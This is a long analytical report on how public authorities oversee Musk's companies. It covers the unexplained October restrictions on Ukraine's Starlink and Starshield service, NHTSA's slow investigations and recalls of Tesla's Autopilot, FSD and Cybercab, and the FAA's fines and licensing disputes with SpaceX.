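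The harm is hard to measure because nobody has published a count of the drones that interceptors would otherwise have stopped. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said in mid-November that Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones that month, twelve times as many as in August. Zelensky said the speed limit was allowing these drones to reach electrical substations. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, expected the limit to put significantly more strain on Ukraine's other air defences. The Senate committee members wrote that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks during the October restriction, but the figures in the article they cited were 1,600 bombs and 2,300 drones in a single week, and interceptor drones are little use against bombs.

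### Who gave the order

Musk was among the first to assign responsibility, writing on 15 October that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so the military or the president decides on any limits. That day, Reuters cited two US officials and a Western official who said the order had come from inside the White House. According to their account, carried in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), Defense Department leaders received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed. A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had heard the same when it called Washington for an explanation.

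The timing supports them. On 9 October two of Trump's negotiators, Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff, had told Ukrainian officials in Miami that Washington was frustrated with Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries. Trump blamed those attacks for high fuel prices shortly before the midterm elections. American officials had also threatened to stop giving Ukraine intelligence about Russian missile launches.

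A senior US official told Reuters, "No such request was ever made by the president." The denial was narrow, and the White House did not respond when asked whether someone else in the administration had made the request. Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further. According to ABC News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026), he said that neither Trump nor anyone else in the administration had directed the restrictions, and he suggested that Musk might have been involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointed to SpaceX's terms of service. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* similarly reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that a decision by Musk led to the restrictions.

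Trump said on 16 October that he was not responsible for the limit on the service and didn't think Musk was. Six days later he said "he put it back", apparently meaning that Musk had restored the service. But *'It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon'* (Arhirova, 2026) quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, as saying on 23 October that he had seen no sign of the limit being lifted.

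On 24 October Musk acknowledged restricting Starlink, though not Starshield. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, reports Musk's explanation that Ukraine had broken the commercial service's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes. Musk added, "That loophole was closed last week." He described the permitted uses as civilian or defensive. Starlink's published terms are stricter, since they say that SpaceX did not design or intend the service for offensive or defensive weapons. Ukraine had used it for both for years. A company that tolerates breaches of its rules for that long can choose when to start enforcing them, and its customer can't predict when it will.

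These statements leave two main ways to read the episode. One is that a single man holds a veto over a war. The CBS News report supports this, and so does Musk's acknowledgement that SpaceX closed off one of the two services. *Elon Musk admits closing Starlink 'loophole' in rant against 'warmongers'* (Kelty, 2026) reports that he also wrote that the Ukrainian front line would collapse immediately without Starlink, adding that this was "NOT a threat". He had said much the same in March 2025. If the claim is true, Ukrainians have reason to worry about Musk's mood even if he never acts on it, which is Pettit's point about the gentle master.

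But "veto" is too strong for what happened in October. Andrii Biletskyi, whose army corps led Ukraine's main counter-attack that summer, said the changes had affected military operations only briefly and hurt civilians more. The US government also has ways to make SpaceX comply. The Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. Musk can probably do a lot of damage before anyone stops him, but he probably couldn't resist a determined president for long.

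The other reading is that the US government controls the service and no one is accountable for restricting it. The Reuters report is the best evidence for this. A president ordering such a limit would not be unusual, because the United States can decide how much military help to give another country, and it openly cut Ukraine off from American intelligence in early 2025. Ukrainians would have no vote on the decision either way, and Americans can't judge it while every official denies having made it.

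Silicon Valley members of Congress, in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), wrote that either a contractor had acted independently or Trump had directed the restriction. Another possibility is that a White House official below the president passed on a request and Musk agreed to it. This would fit the anonymous accounts, the carefully worded denial, and Vice President JD Vance's remark that Musk understandably didn't want to get involved in the war "without the United States government effectively directing him on what to do". It would also explain why limits on two supposedly separate services appeared in the same week. But it is an inference, and Rubio's denial contradicts it. If it is right, Musk and the administration could each have refused, and each has been able to blame the other.

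Congress has not yet settled the matter. On 15 October the nine senators, four of them Republicans, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out whether any US official had approved the disruption or known of it in advance. Four days later DeLauro and McCollum (2026), senior Democrats on the House committee that funds the Pentagon, asked Hegseth to report within thirty days on who had authorised the limits and under what authority. On 13 November the Senate committee members told Musk to preserve SpaceX's records and answer their questions by the end of the month. They wrote that SpaceX had not yet explained who authorised the restrictions or how far it could impose or reverse them on its own. Such letters can embarrass a company or a department, but only a subpoena can compel an answer, and the minority party normally can't issue one.

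Political pressure may well have helped restore the service in eleven days. But seven weeks after the first restriction, the public still did not know who had ordered it, and Ukraine was reporting another restriction.

### Contracts, rival networks and control of the firm

Better contracts would be the quickest remedy. The nine senators wrote that Ukraine's previous service arrangement had given it unlimited speed, and that the US Space Force administers at least some of the contracts. If a contract guarantees unlimited speed, SpaceX would breach it by imposing a limit on its own initiative, and the Pentagon could withhold payment. Future contracts could require a written order from a named official before any restriction, advance notice to the army affected, and a log of network changes that an independent auditor can read.

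Such terms would cost little and work well against an executive acting alone. They would be much less effective if the US government gave the order, because the Pentagon is the customer and could waive its own protection. Poland and other governments that pay for Ukrainian terminals could negotiate their own guarantees with SpaceX, but compensation paid months later would not help Ukraine shoot down drones during a cutoff. As Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also shows, a buyer and a supplier can disagree about who controls a product after the sale.

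The Silicon Valley members suggested using other federal money as leverage, including more than $700 million for SpaceX to provide rural broadband. Congress could withhold that money more easily than it could stop buying launches or military satellites, because other companies can connect rural homes. But withholding it would also hurt households that have nothing to do with the war.

A second network that neither Musk nor the White House controlled would help, whichever account of October is right. The nearest candidate is OneWeb, which has about 650 satellites and belongs to the French company Eutelsat, in which the French and British governments both own shares. But OneWeb's terminals are larger and more expensive than Starlink's, and in April 2025 Eutelsat's chief executive told Reuters that Ukraine had fewer than a thousand of them. The European Union's own network, Iris, is further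 off. The EU signed the contract for about 290 satellites in December 2024, and full service is expected around 2030. Slobodian's worry about European unity applies here, because any government that leaves the project makes it slower and more expensive for the others.

The American alternatives would do less for Ukraine. Amazon is building a constellation of more than 3,000 satellites, which would end SpaceX's advantage if it matched Starlink's price and terminals, but Amazon is subject to the same president's authority. The Pentagon has bought dedicated Starshield satellites, and its Space Development Agency is buying communications satellites from several other manufacturers. These purchases protect American forces if SpaceX changes its mind, but they leave Ukraine exposed to a change of policy in Washington. OneWeb and Amazon aren't fully independent of SpaceX either, since both have used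 its rockets to launch their satellites.

Until a full substitute for Starlink exists, Ukraine can reduce the damage from a cut-off by spreading its traffic across other networks. Ground-based radio relays could carry some of the signals for interceptors, which mostly fly over Ukrainian territory, but drones that strike far behind Russian lines have no equivalent alternative.

The most ambitious proposal is democratic control of the company. SpaceX's other shareholders can't provide it, because Musk controls most of the votes. The state could nationalise the network, regulate it as a utility, or take a "golden share" with a veto over certain decisions, as the US government did with US Steel in 2025. Each could stop an owner from restricting service on a whim. But nationalisation or a golden share would probably give that power to the executive branch, where Reuters' sources say the October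 order began. Public ownership would therefore make the network accountable only if someone outside the White House could find out how officials used it.

Without buying anything, Congress could pass a law that forbids contractors to restrict an allied army's communications unless they have a signed order or face a technical emergency. The law could also require the government to send each order to the relevant committees within a few days. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 already requires presidents to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and they have generally filed the reports even while disputing the law's other limits. The Senate committee members say they are considering legislation but have not said what it would contain. A disclosure law would not guarantee Ukraine a connection, because a president could still sign an order restricting it and American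 voters might approve.

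## Tesla's driver assistance and the US road safety regulator

Ukraine could ask SpaceX to restore its connections but had no authority to order it to. American road users have more legal protection, because NHTSA can demand Tesla's records, fine the company and order a recall. It is unclear whether the agency can use these powers before Tesla's decisions affect road users.

Tesla has two main driver-assistance systems. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. Tesla classes both as Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, so the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible for what the car does.

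Musk has made some of the important choices himself. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 in favour of cameras alone, and The Washington Post reported in March 2023, citing former employees, that Musk had insisted on this over engineers' objections. In December 2025 a user asked on X whether the latest version of FSD let drivers text at the wheel, and Musk answered that it did, depending on surrounding traffic. Most states forbid texting while driving.

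### From complaint to recall

Under a 1966 US law, carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA tests a sample afterwards, whereas in the European Union a public authority must approve a new model before it goes on sale. The US federal safety standards cover things like brakes, lights and seat belts. None specifies how well driver-assistance software must detect what is on the road or keep the driver attentive, so Tesla needed no federal permission to release Autopilot or FSD. To restrict them, NHTSA normally has to show that they have a defect creating an unreasonable safety risk.

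A case usually goes through these steps:

1. Owners complain, and carmakers report deaths, injuries and other signs of trouble. Since June 2021, a rule called the Standing General Order has also made companies report certain crashes that happen while driver assistance is on or shortly after. Anyone can petition for an investigation.
2. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators ask the manufacturer for data and judge whether the problem looks real.
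3. In an engineering analysis, they test vehicles, study individual crashes and may compare rival products. Krisher (2022), in *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*, called this the final stage and wrote that NHTSA usually decides within a year whether to seek a recall.
4. If they find a defect, the agency asks for a recall. The manufacturer usually agrees and files a report that describes the defect and the remedy. If it refuses, NHTSA can hold a public meeting and order the recall, and the company can fight the order in court.
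5. If the remedy doesn't seem to work, NHTSA can open a further investigation called a recall query.

A contested order could take years to resolve, so NHTSA and the manufacturer both have reason to negotiate. A negotiated fix comes sooner, and the manufacturer gets to design it.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021 because of 11 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 17 people and killed one, according to autoevolution. On 8 June 2022, the agency began an engineering analysis and widened the case from 765,000 cars to 830,000, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*. The first resulting recall, in February 2023, covered about 363,000 cars with a test version of FSD. Tesla recalled Autopilot on 12 December 2023, 28 months after the case opened. That recall covered 2,031,220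 cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads.

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), and set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Thirteen of those 211 crashes killed a total of 14 people. In another 145, the car left a slippery road. In the last 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident, and the car drifted off the road.

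NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) provides the best evidence that drivers weren't watching. In 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could work out when the hazard became visible, it was in view for at least five seconds before the impact. These drivers had also satisfied Tesla's own attention checks. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined a system that did a lot of the driving with weak checks on the driver's attention. Autopilot also resisted drivers who tried to steer, and then switched its own steering off, whereas the rival systems that NHTSA tested let drivers make small corrections. A study of crashes can't measure how many others Autopilot prevented, but NHTSA only needed to show that Tesla could have avoided many of these crashes with better safeguards, not that Autopilot was worse than an unaided driver. Tesla agreed to the recall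 but said it did not accept the agency's analysis.

The remedy was new software with more prominent warnings and stricter attention checks. By January 2026, 98.8 percent of the cars had it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is an advantage of software, because owners usually have to take a recalled car to a garage and many never do.

NHTSA soon doubted that the remedy worked. On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the engineering analysis, it opened a recall query. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 relevant crashes in cars that already had the new software. Owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy, and NHTSA found that they could turn it on or off while driving. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference in when the warnings began. It also asked why Tesla had released other, apparently related updates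 outside the recall.

By early December 2026, more than 31 months later, NHTSA had apparently still not announced a result, so checking the remedy has taken longer than obtaining it. The recall itself came almost six years after the earliest crashes that the investigators analysed, which happened in early 2018.

### The Full Self-Driving investigations

The first FSD investigation concerns the camera-only design. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In one crash, in November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered 2,410,002 cars.

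NHTSA's investigation took 17 months to reach an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026. By then the agency had counted nine crashes and the case covered 3,203,754 cars. Tesla's software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes investigators reviewed, the software failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before the impact.

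Tesla began developing a better version on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after submitting a report on it. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said a breakthrough had eliminated the problem of glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

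The agency's latest known step was a data request sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026. It gave Tesla until 12 August to answer, then allowed six more weeks for eight of the questions, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). More than two years after the case opened, there has been no recall.

NHTSA opened the second investigation on 7 October 2025. It covers 2,882,566 cars and began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Most of the reports involved cars that drove through red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla took action there before the formal investigation began. This shows that the company can respond quickly to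 a local problem, but it is little evidence of how the cars behave at other intersections.

Carrier Management (2025) noted that a recall could follow. But 58 reports among nearly 2.9 million cars do not by themselves show that FSD breaks the law more often than people do. Forty-four of the reports were owners' complaints, and other incidents may have gone unreported. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA put the number of reports at 80 and asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each month with FSD on and off, figures it could use to calculate a rate per mile (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

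The answers were due on 19 January 2026. Tesla asked for more time because, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), it was answering two other large requests from the agency over the holidays and had 8,313 records left to check by hand, at about 300 a day. After three more extensions, the last part was due on 17 April, almost three months after the original deadline. Electrek (2026) called this "a pattern of delays". The agency agreed to every extension, and careful answers are worth some delay. The slow checking is harder to excuse, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars could presumably have hired more people to read the records. The case was apparently still a preliminary evaluation in December 2026, after 14 months.

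### Robotaxis without steering wheels

Tesla's Cybercab is a robotaxi without a fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. A manufacturer whose design doesn't meet a federal standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which usually limits the manufacturer to 2,500 vehicles a year. General Motors applied for one in 2022 for a driverless shuttle and was still waiting when it dropped the project in 2024. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab met every standard that applied to it.

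Tesla's Cybercab began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit of its certification that day. The agency is examining how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that particular safety standards don't apply to the vehicle, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Later that month, NHTSA asked whether a human could drive a Cybercab, as Scott (2026) reports in *NHTSA Presses Tesla*. If someone can plug in a controller and drive it, Tesla will probably find it harder to argue that rules about drivers' controls are irrelevant.

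NHTSA started the audit promptly. By comparison, it took until March 2023 to open a formal investigation of Amazon-owned Zoox, which had certified its own robotaxi in 2022. But the Cybercabs carried paying passengers while the agency examined whether they were legal, and the audit covers about 1,000 of them.

On 23 September a member of the public petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in school zones, and supplied three links to videos. The agency opened a review on 9 October, when it knew of four incidents and no crashes (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Granting the petition would only start an investigation. By law, the agency must grant or deny it within 120 days of its filing, by late January 2027.

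States can act much faster where they license driverless cars. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then a GM subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later. It could act this quickly because Cruise needed the permits to operate, and the state could suspend them without first proving a defect in every car.

### Late, redacted and disputed crash data

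In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting because Tesla had submitted many reports months after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists more than 120 such reports, including one about a crash that prompted the poor-visibility investigation. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. No public evidence shows that Tesla delayed the reports on purpose, but the effect on investigators is similar whether or not the delay was deliberate.

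The public sees less than NHTSA does because companies can ask the agency to keep parts of their crash reports confidential, and Tesla routinely does so. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a New Jersey crash that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla reported that driver assistance was on and redacted the details. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) covers two deaths in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons for those as well. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths with the same gaps in the public record.

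When The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the redacted data in 2025, Tesla argued that it should stay secret because rivals could use it to judge how well each version of Tesla's software works. The argument has some merit, and the agency can still investigate, but the redactions stop journalists and researchers from checking whether the agency has missed something.

They can also make Tesla look worse than it should. In June 2026 a Model 3 that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, one of nearly 50 it has begun into Teslas since 2016 (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot,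 according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A public report that gave only the system's status would have misled readers.

NHTSA has also cleared Tesla of some accusations. In December 2026 it rejected a petition about sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million cars, after finding no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw caused the incidents it reviewed (Lee-Jones, 2026, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*).

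Tesla's strongest defence is that its systems save lives. Nearly 40,000 people a year have recently died on American roads, mostly because of human error, so if regulators held back a safer system, more people would die. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with a US average of one for every 702,000 miles, which would make Autopilot nine times safer.

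The two figures don't count the same things, however. Tesla mostly counts only crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in just 18 percent of police-reported crashes. If the US average covers all police-reported crashes, counting only those in which airbags deployed would change it to about one per 3.9 million miles, and Tesla's advantage would shrink from nine times to about 1.6 times. This adjustment is rough, but the remaining advantage could easily come from people using Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and they can fail to report a crash if they have no mobile signal or the impact breaks the antenna.

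Similar doubts surround FSD. In June 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat and longstanding critic of Tesla, asked NHTSA to act on a Reuters investigation into the company's claim that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), he called the supporting analysis "weak and misleading". This does not show that FSD is more dangerous than an ordinary driver. Tesla has the figures needed to settle the question but has not made them public.

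NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for encouraging drivers to trust the system too much, but its main powers concern defects, not advertising. In July 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which could threaten Tesla's licence to sell cars, accused the company of misleading buyers with the names of both systems. Tesla had changed its marketing in the state by February 2026.

### The Benavides verdict

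Injured people can sue when regulators are slow. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay more than $240 million, PBS reported. The jurors assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and two thirds to the driver. About $200 million of the award was punitive damages, which are meant to deter.

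Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, but an appeals court could still reduce the award or order a new trial.

Courts can scrutinize a company in ways that NHTSA often doesn't. In this case, lawyers questioned Tesla's employees under oath, and the jury considered how Musk and the company had described Autopilot as well as how it worked. The Washington Post reported that an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find. The verdict also gave other victims reason to think they might win, after Tesla had won two earlier Autopilot trials in California in 2023.

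The verdict is a poor substitute for regulation. It came more than six years after the crash and 20 months after the recall. The jury could award money but could not order Tesla to change the software in other cars. Most lawsuits settle, often on confidential terms, so the evidence may never become public. The $240 million award is a small sum for Tesla, though dozens of similar verdicts would add up to a large one.

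### Whether the delays reflect Musk's influence

Five NHTSA investigations give a sense of how quickly the agency moves with Tesla, including two not yet discussed. One concerned a loss of power steering in about 376,000 cars (Quartz, 2026). The other concerned a feature that lets owners summon a parked car by phone. NHTSA closed that investigation after finding about 100 minor crashes and no injuries (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026).

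| Investigation | Opened | Engineering analysis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | August 2021 | After 10 months | Recall after 28 months |
| Power steering | July 2023 | After 7 months | Recall after about 19 months |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | After 17 months | Apparently open after 25 months |
| Remote summoning | January 2025 | None | Closed after 15 months |
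| FSD traffic violations | October 2025 | None | Apparently open after 14 months |

The Autopilot case took the longest to reach a recall. It ran entirely under President Biden, whose administration was on poor terms with Musk, so political favour is unlikely to explain the delay.

NHTSA has been much slower with a company that had no famous owner. In 2014 GM began recalling about 2.6 million cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Some GM engineers had known about the switches for around a decade. NHTSA staff considered a formal investigation in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. A compensation fund eventually linked 124 deaths to the defect. A lawsuit over one of those deaths exposed the problem when an engineer working for the family's lawyer found that GM had quietly changed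 the part. GM had also hidden the defect from NHTSA, so the case is better evidence that the agency can be slow with any company than of how quickly it normally acts.

Ford's BlueCruise is a closer match for Tesla's systems. NHTSA began investigating it in April 2024, after fatal crashes into stationary vehicles, and moved to an engineering analysis nine months later, in January 2025. NHTSA took about as long to reach that stage with Autopilot, and roughly twice as long in its investigation of FSD in poor visibility.

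In October 2025, the agency began investigating how robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, behaved around stopped school buses, and Waymo announced a recall about two months later, in December. The fix may not have worked. CBT News reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished updating its software. Waymo's case was also simpler than Tesla's, because a robotaxi has no driver who might share the blame.

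The one Tesla case that looks unusually slow is the investigation of FSD in poor visibility. Most of its preliminary stage fell in 2025, when NHTSA lost a large part of its workforce. In February, while Musk was helping to run DOGE, the government dismissed about 4 percent of the agency's staff, including several people in a small office that dealt with automated vehicles. After voluntary departures, the total fell from about 770 to about 555, according to Reuters. These losses could explain the delay without anyone having asked for leniency. But that doesn't clear Musk entirely, because an executive who helps to cut the government's staff may weaken his own regulator whether he means to or not. NHTSA was also missing its own deadlines for defect investigations before the cuts, as the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2023.

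There is better evidence of influence over the rules. In December 2024 Reuters reported that advisers to Trump, whose campaign Musk had just helped to fund, wanted to abolish the crash-reporting order, which Tesla disliked. NHTSA kept the order but relaxed it in June 2025. Among other changes, companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle was towed. Tesla reports far more of these crashes than any other company, so it probably gained most. But other carmakers had also complained about the paperwork, and nobody has shown that Musk asked for the change.

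The agency kept investigating Tesla during Trump's second term. It opened the audit of late crash reports, the traffic-violations case and the Cybercab audit, and moved the poor-visibility case to an engineering analysis. If Musk tried to use his connections to end these investigations, he did not succeed.

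## SpaceX's launches and the US aviation regulator

Unlike Tesla with its software, SpaceX needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can launch a commercial rocket. Musk has complained for years that the FAA takes too long to give it, and some of his complaints were justified. In September 2024, after the FAA proposed to fine SpaceX, he called on its head to resign. Four months later the head had left and Musk was working in the government, but it is unclear whether Musk had anything to do with the departure.

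### What a launch licence covers

The FAA licenses launches to protect people not involved in the flight. A licence does not certify that a rocket will work or that it is safe to ride in. Since 2004 Congress has barred the agency from regulating passenger safety, a ban due to expire in 2028.

The company must show that the expected number of serious injuries and deaths among the public, excluding people in aircraft, is no more than 1 in 10,000 per launch. Aircraft must stay out of any area where their chance of being hit by dangerous debris is above one in a million. The company must then operate as its application described, and it may need a change to the licence before moving its control room or fuel tanks. Inspectors can watch the preparations and the countdown. According to the FAA's *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap*, the agency can fine a company, suspend or revoke its licence, or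 issue an emergency order.

By law, the FAA has 180 days to decide on a new licence. It averaged 151 days in 2024, according to Payload's *SpaceX vs. FAA*. In September 2025 the FAA reported an average of 93 days for the previous two years, though the two figures may not cover the same licences. The 180 days start only when the agency accepts an application, and a company can spend months in preliminary talks before then.

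The FAA's rules list nine kinds of event that count as a mishap, including a death, the unplanned loss of the rocket and dangerous debris landing outside the planned area. The company must preserve the evidence and file a preliminary report within five days. It then usually investigates its own failure under the agency's supervision to find the root cause and ways to prevent a recurrence. The rocket can fly again once the FAA accepts the final report and the company makes the corrections. The agency can also let flights resume before the investigation ends if it decides the risk to the public is acceptable.

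The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023) that the FAA had always let the company lead the investigation when the agency could have led it instead. The FAA had no criteria for making that choice and had not evaluated how well the process worked. A company knows its own rocket best, but it also has a financial interest in finishing the investigation quickly.

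### The fines of September 2024

On 17 September 2024 the FAA (2024) proposed to fine SpaceX $633,009 over two launches from Florida in the summer of 2023. SpaceX answered in a letter to members of Congress, which Payload summarised.

| Alleged breach | Proposed fine | SpaceX's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Used an unapproved control room on 18 June 2023 | $175,000 | The move did not need approval |
| Skipped a readiness poll two hours before the same launch | $175,000 | No rule explicitly required a poll at that point, and SpaceX held one later |
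| Used an unapproved propellant farm on 28 July 2023 | $283,009 | Military safety officials had approved it, and the FAA did not stop the launch |

SpaceX asked for the control room change on 2 May 2023. The FAA approved it 110 days later, two months after the launch, without requesting more information. This supports the complaint that the agency was slow. The FAA eventually approved the propellant farm too, so it evidently did not consider the site unsafe.

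The propellant case is the odder of the two. SpaceX says that a letter telling it to stand down arrived during the countdown, and that an FAA official then spoke to an employee by phone but did not insist on stopping. *SpaceX claims the FAA did not stop it from breaking regulations* (Space Explored, 2024) reports that the company said the agency's leadership was on the call. If so, the FAA could have overruled SpaceX within minutes but chose not to, then took almost 14 months to propose a penalty. But this is the company's version, and the agency declined to comment on an open case. A propellant farm can also explode, so checking its distance from other people serves a real safety purpose, even when the distance turns out to be safe.

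Musk called the fines "More lawfare" and threatened to sue, as Einhorn (2024) reported in *Musk slams FAA fine on SpaceX, threatens to sue for ‘regulatory overreach’*. Less than a week later, he publicly called for FAA administrator Mike Whitaker to resign, according to HuffPost UK's *Last FAA Chief Quit Following Pressure From Elon Musk*. SpaceX apparently never filed the lawsuit.

SpaceX and the FAA were also arguing about Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing for the Moon and Mars. SpaceX said its fifth test flight had been ready since early August 2024, while the FAA expected to decide in late November. The company blamed the delay on environmental analysis it considered needless, and the agency replied that SpaceX had changed the flight plan. Musk wrote that without "radical reform at the FAA" humanity would never leave Earth. Whitaker told a House hearing that SpaceX, after 20 years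 in business, should "operate at the highest level of safety". The FAA issued the licence on 12 October, about six weeks earlier than it had predicted. Staff may have finished early, or the public attacks may have hurried them.

By early December 2026, neither the FAA nor SpaceX had apparently announced what became of the fines. At a confirmation hearing in January 2025, Senator Ted Cruz called them excessive and asked Sean Duffy, Trump's nominee for transportation secretary, what he would do about them. Duffy, who would oversee the FAA, promised "a review", according to Federal News Network's *Transportation secretary pick vows to buck any pressure to help Elon Musk*. He may have dropped the fines, but the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that he did. Boeing paid the FAA $3.1 million in January 2026, and the public learned of it only in September, as BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid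 US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reports. Senator Richard Blumenthal had said that Boeing could absorb such a fine as a cost of doing business. SpaceX could likewise absorb $633,009, a trivial sum for the company, but a suspended licence would hurt it far more.

### Why the FAA's administrator left

In *Thank You*, Whitaker (2024) told FAA staff on 12 December 2024 that he would leave on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. The Senate had confirmed him 98–0 for a term that ran to 2028. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump named Chris Rocheleau as acting replacement on 30 January.

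The timing of Whitaker's departure was unusual. FAA administrators serve five-year terms that can outlast a president, and Jane Garvey, Michael Huerta and Steve Dickson all stayed on when the White House changed parties in 2001, 2017 and 2021. Musk had demanded Whitaker's resignation and had since become one of the new president's closest allies. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren concluded that Musk had got what he wanted (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

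But no public evidence shows that Musk or Trump asked Whitaker to go. CNN's *Sen. Warren demands Musk explain potential involvement in FAA administrator’s resignation* (2025) reported that Warren's letter asked Musk whether he had talked to or about Whitaker before the resignation, so she didn't know either. PolitiFact found that a widely shared post saying Musk had persuaded Trump to push Whitaker out began as satire. Whitaker may have expected Trump to replace him anyway, or may not have wanted to work for him.

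Even if Musk had no part in the administrator's departure, later administrators know that SpaceX's owner campaigned publicly against the last one to fine the company, who left office within months. The fines were among dozens of federal matters pending against Musk's companies when he joined the government.

### Starship debris and passenger planes

On 16 January 2025, four days before Whitaker left, the seventh Starship test flight exploded over the Caribbean. Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026), in *We're Too Close to the Debris*, used flight-tracking data to identify 21 planes that appeared to turn suddenly to leave or avoid the danger zone. One plane with 283 passengers was running low on fuel, so its pilot declared an emergency and crossed the zone to reach an airport. Debris fell across an area nearly the size of New Jersey and damaged a car in the Turks and Caicos Islands, but no one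 was hurt.

The sudden diversions were dangerous in themselves. At least two planes came too close to each other and a controller had to intervene, according to FAA documents described in a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. An air traffic facility in New York described the controllers' extra workload in a report as a "potential extreme safety risk". Iberia, one of the airlines affected, said its flight had passed through the area only after the debris had fallen.

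Such assurances are hard to check. The FAA reopened the airspace after 86 minutes, and according to the documents, debris fell for about 50 minutes. But Shana Diez, a SpaceX executive, told a conference that it took "hours" for everything to come down. Her remark suggests that the FAA didn't know when the sky was clear. It doesn't show that planes were in serious danger after 86 minutes, because the last pieces to land would mostly have been light.

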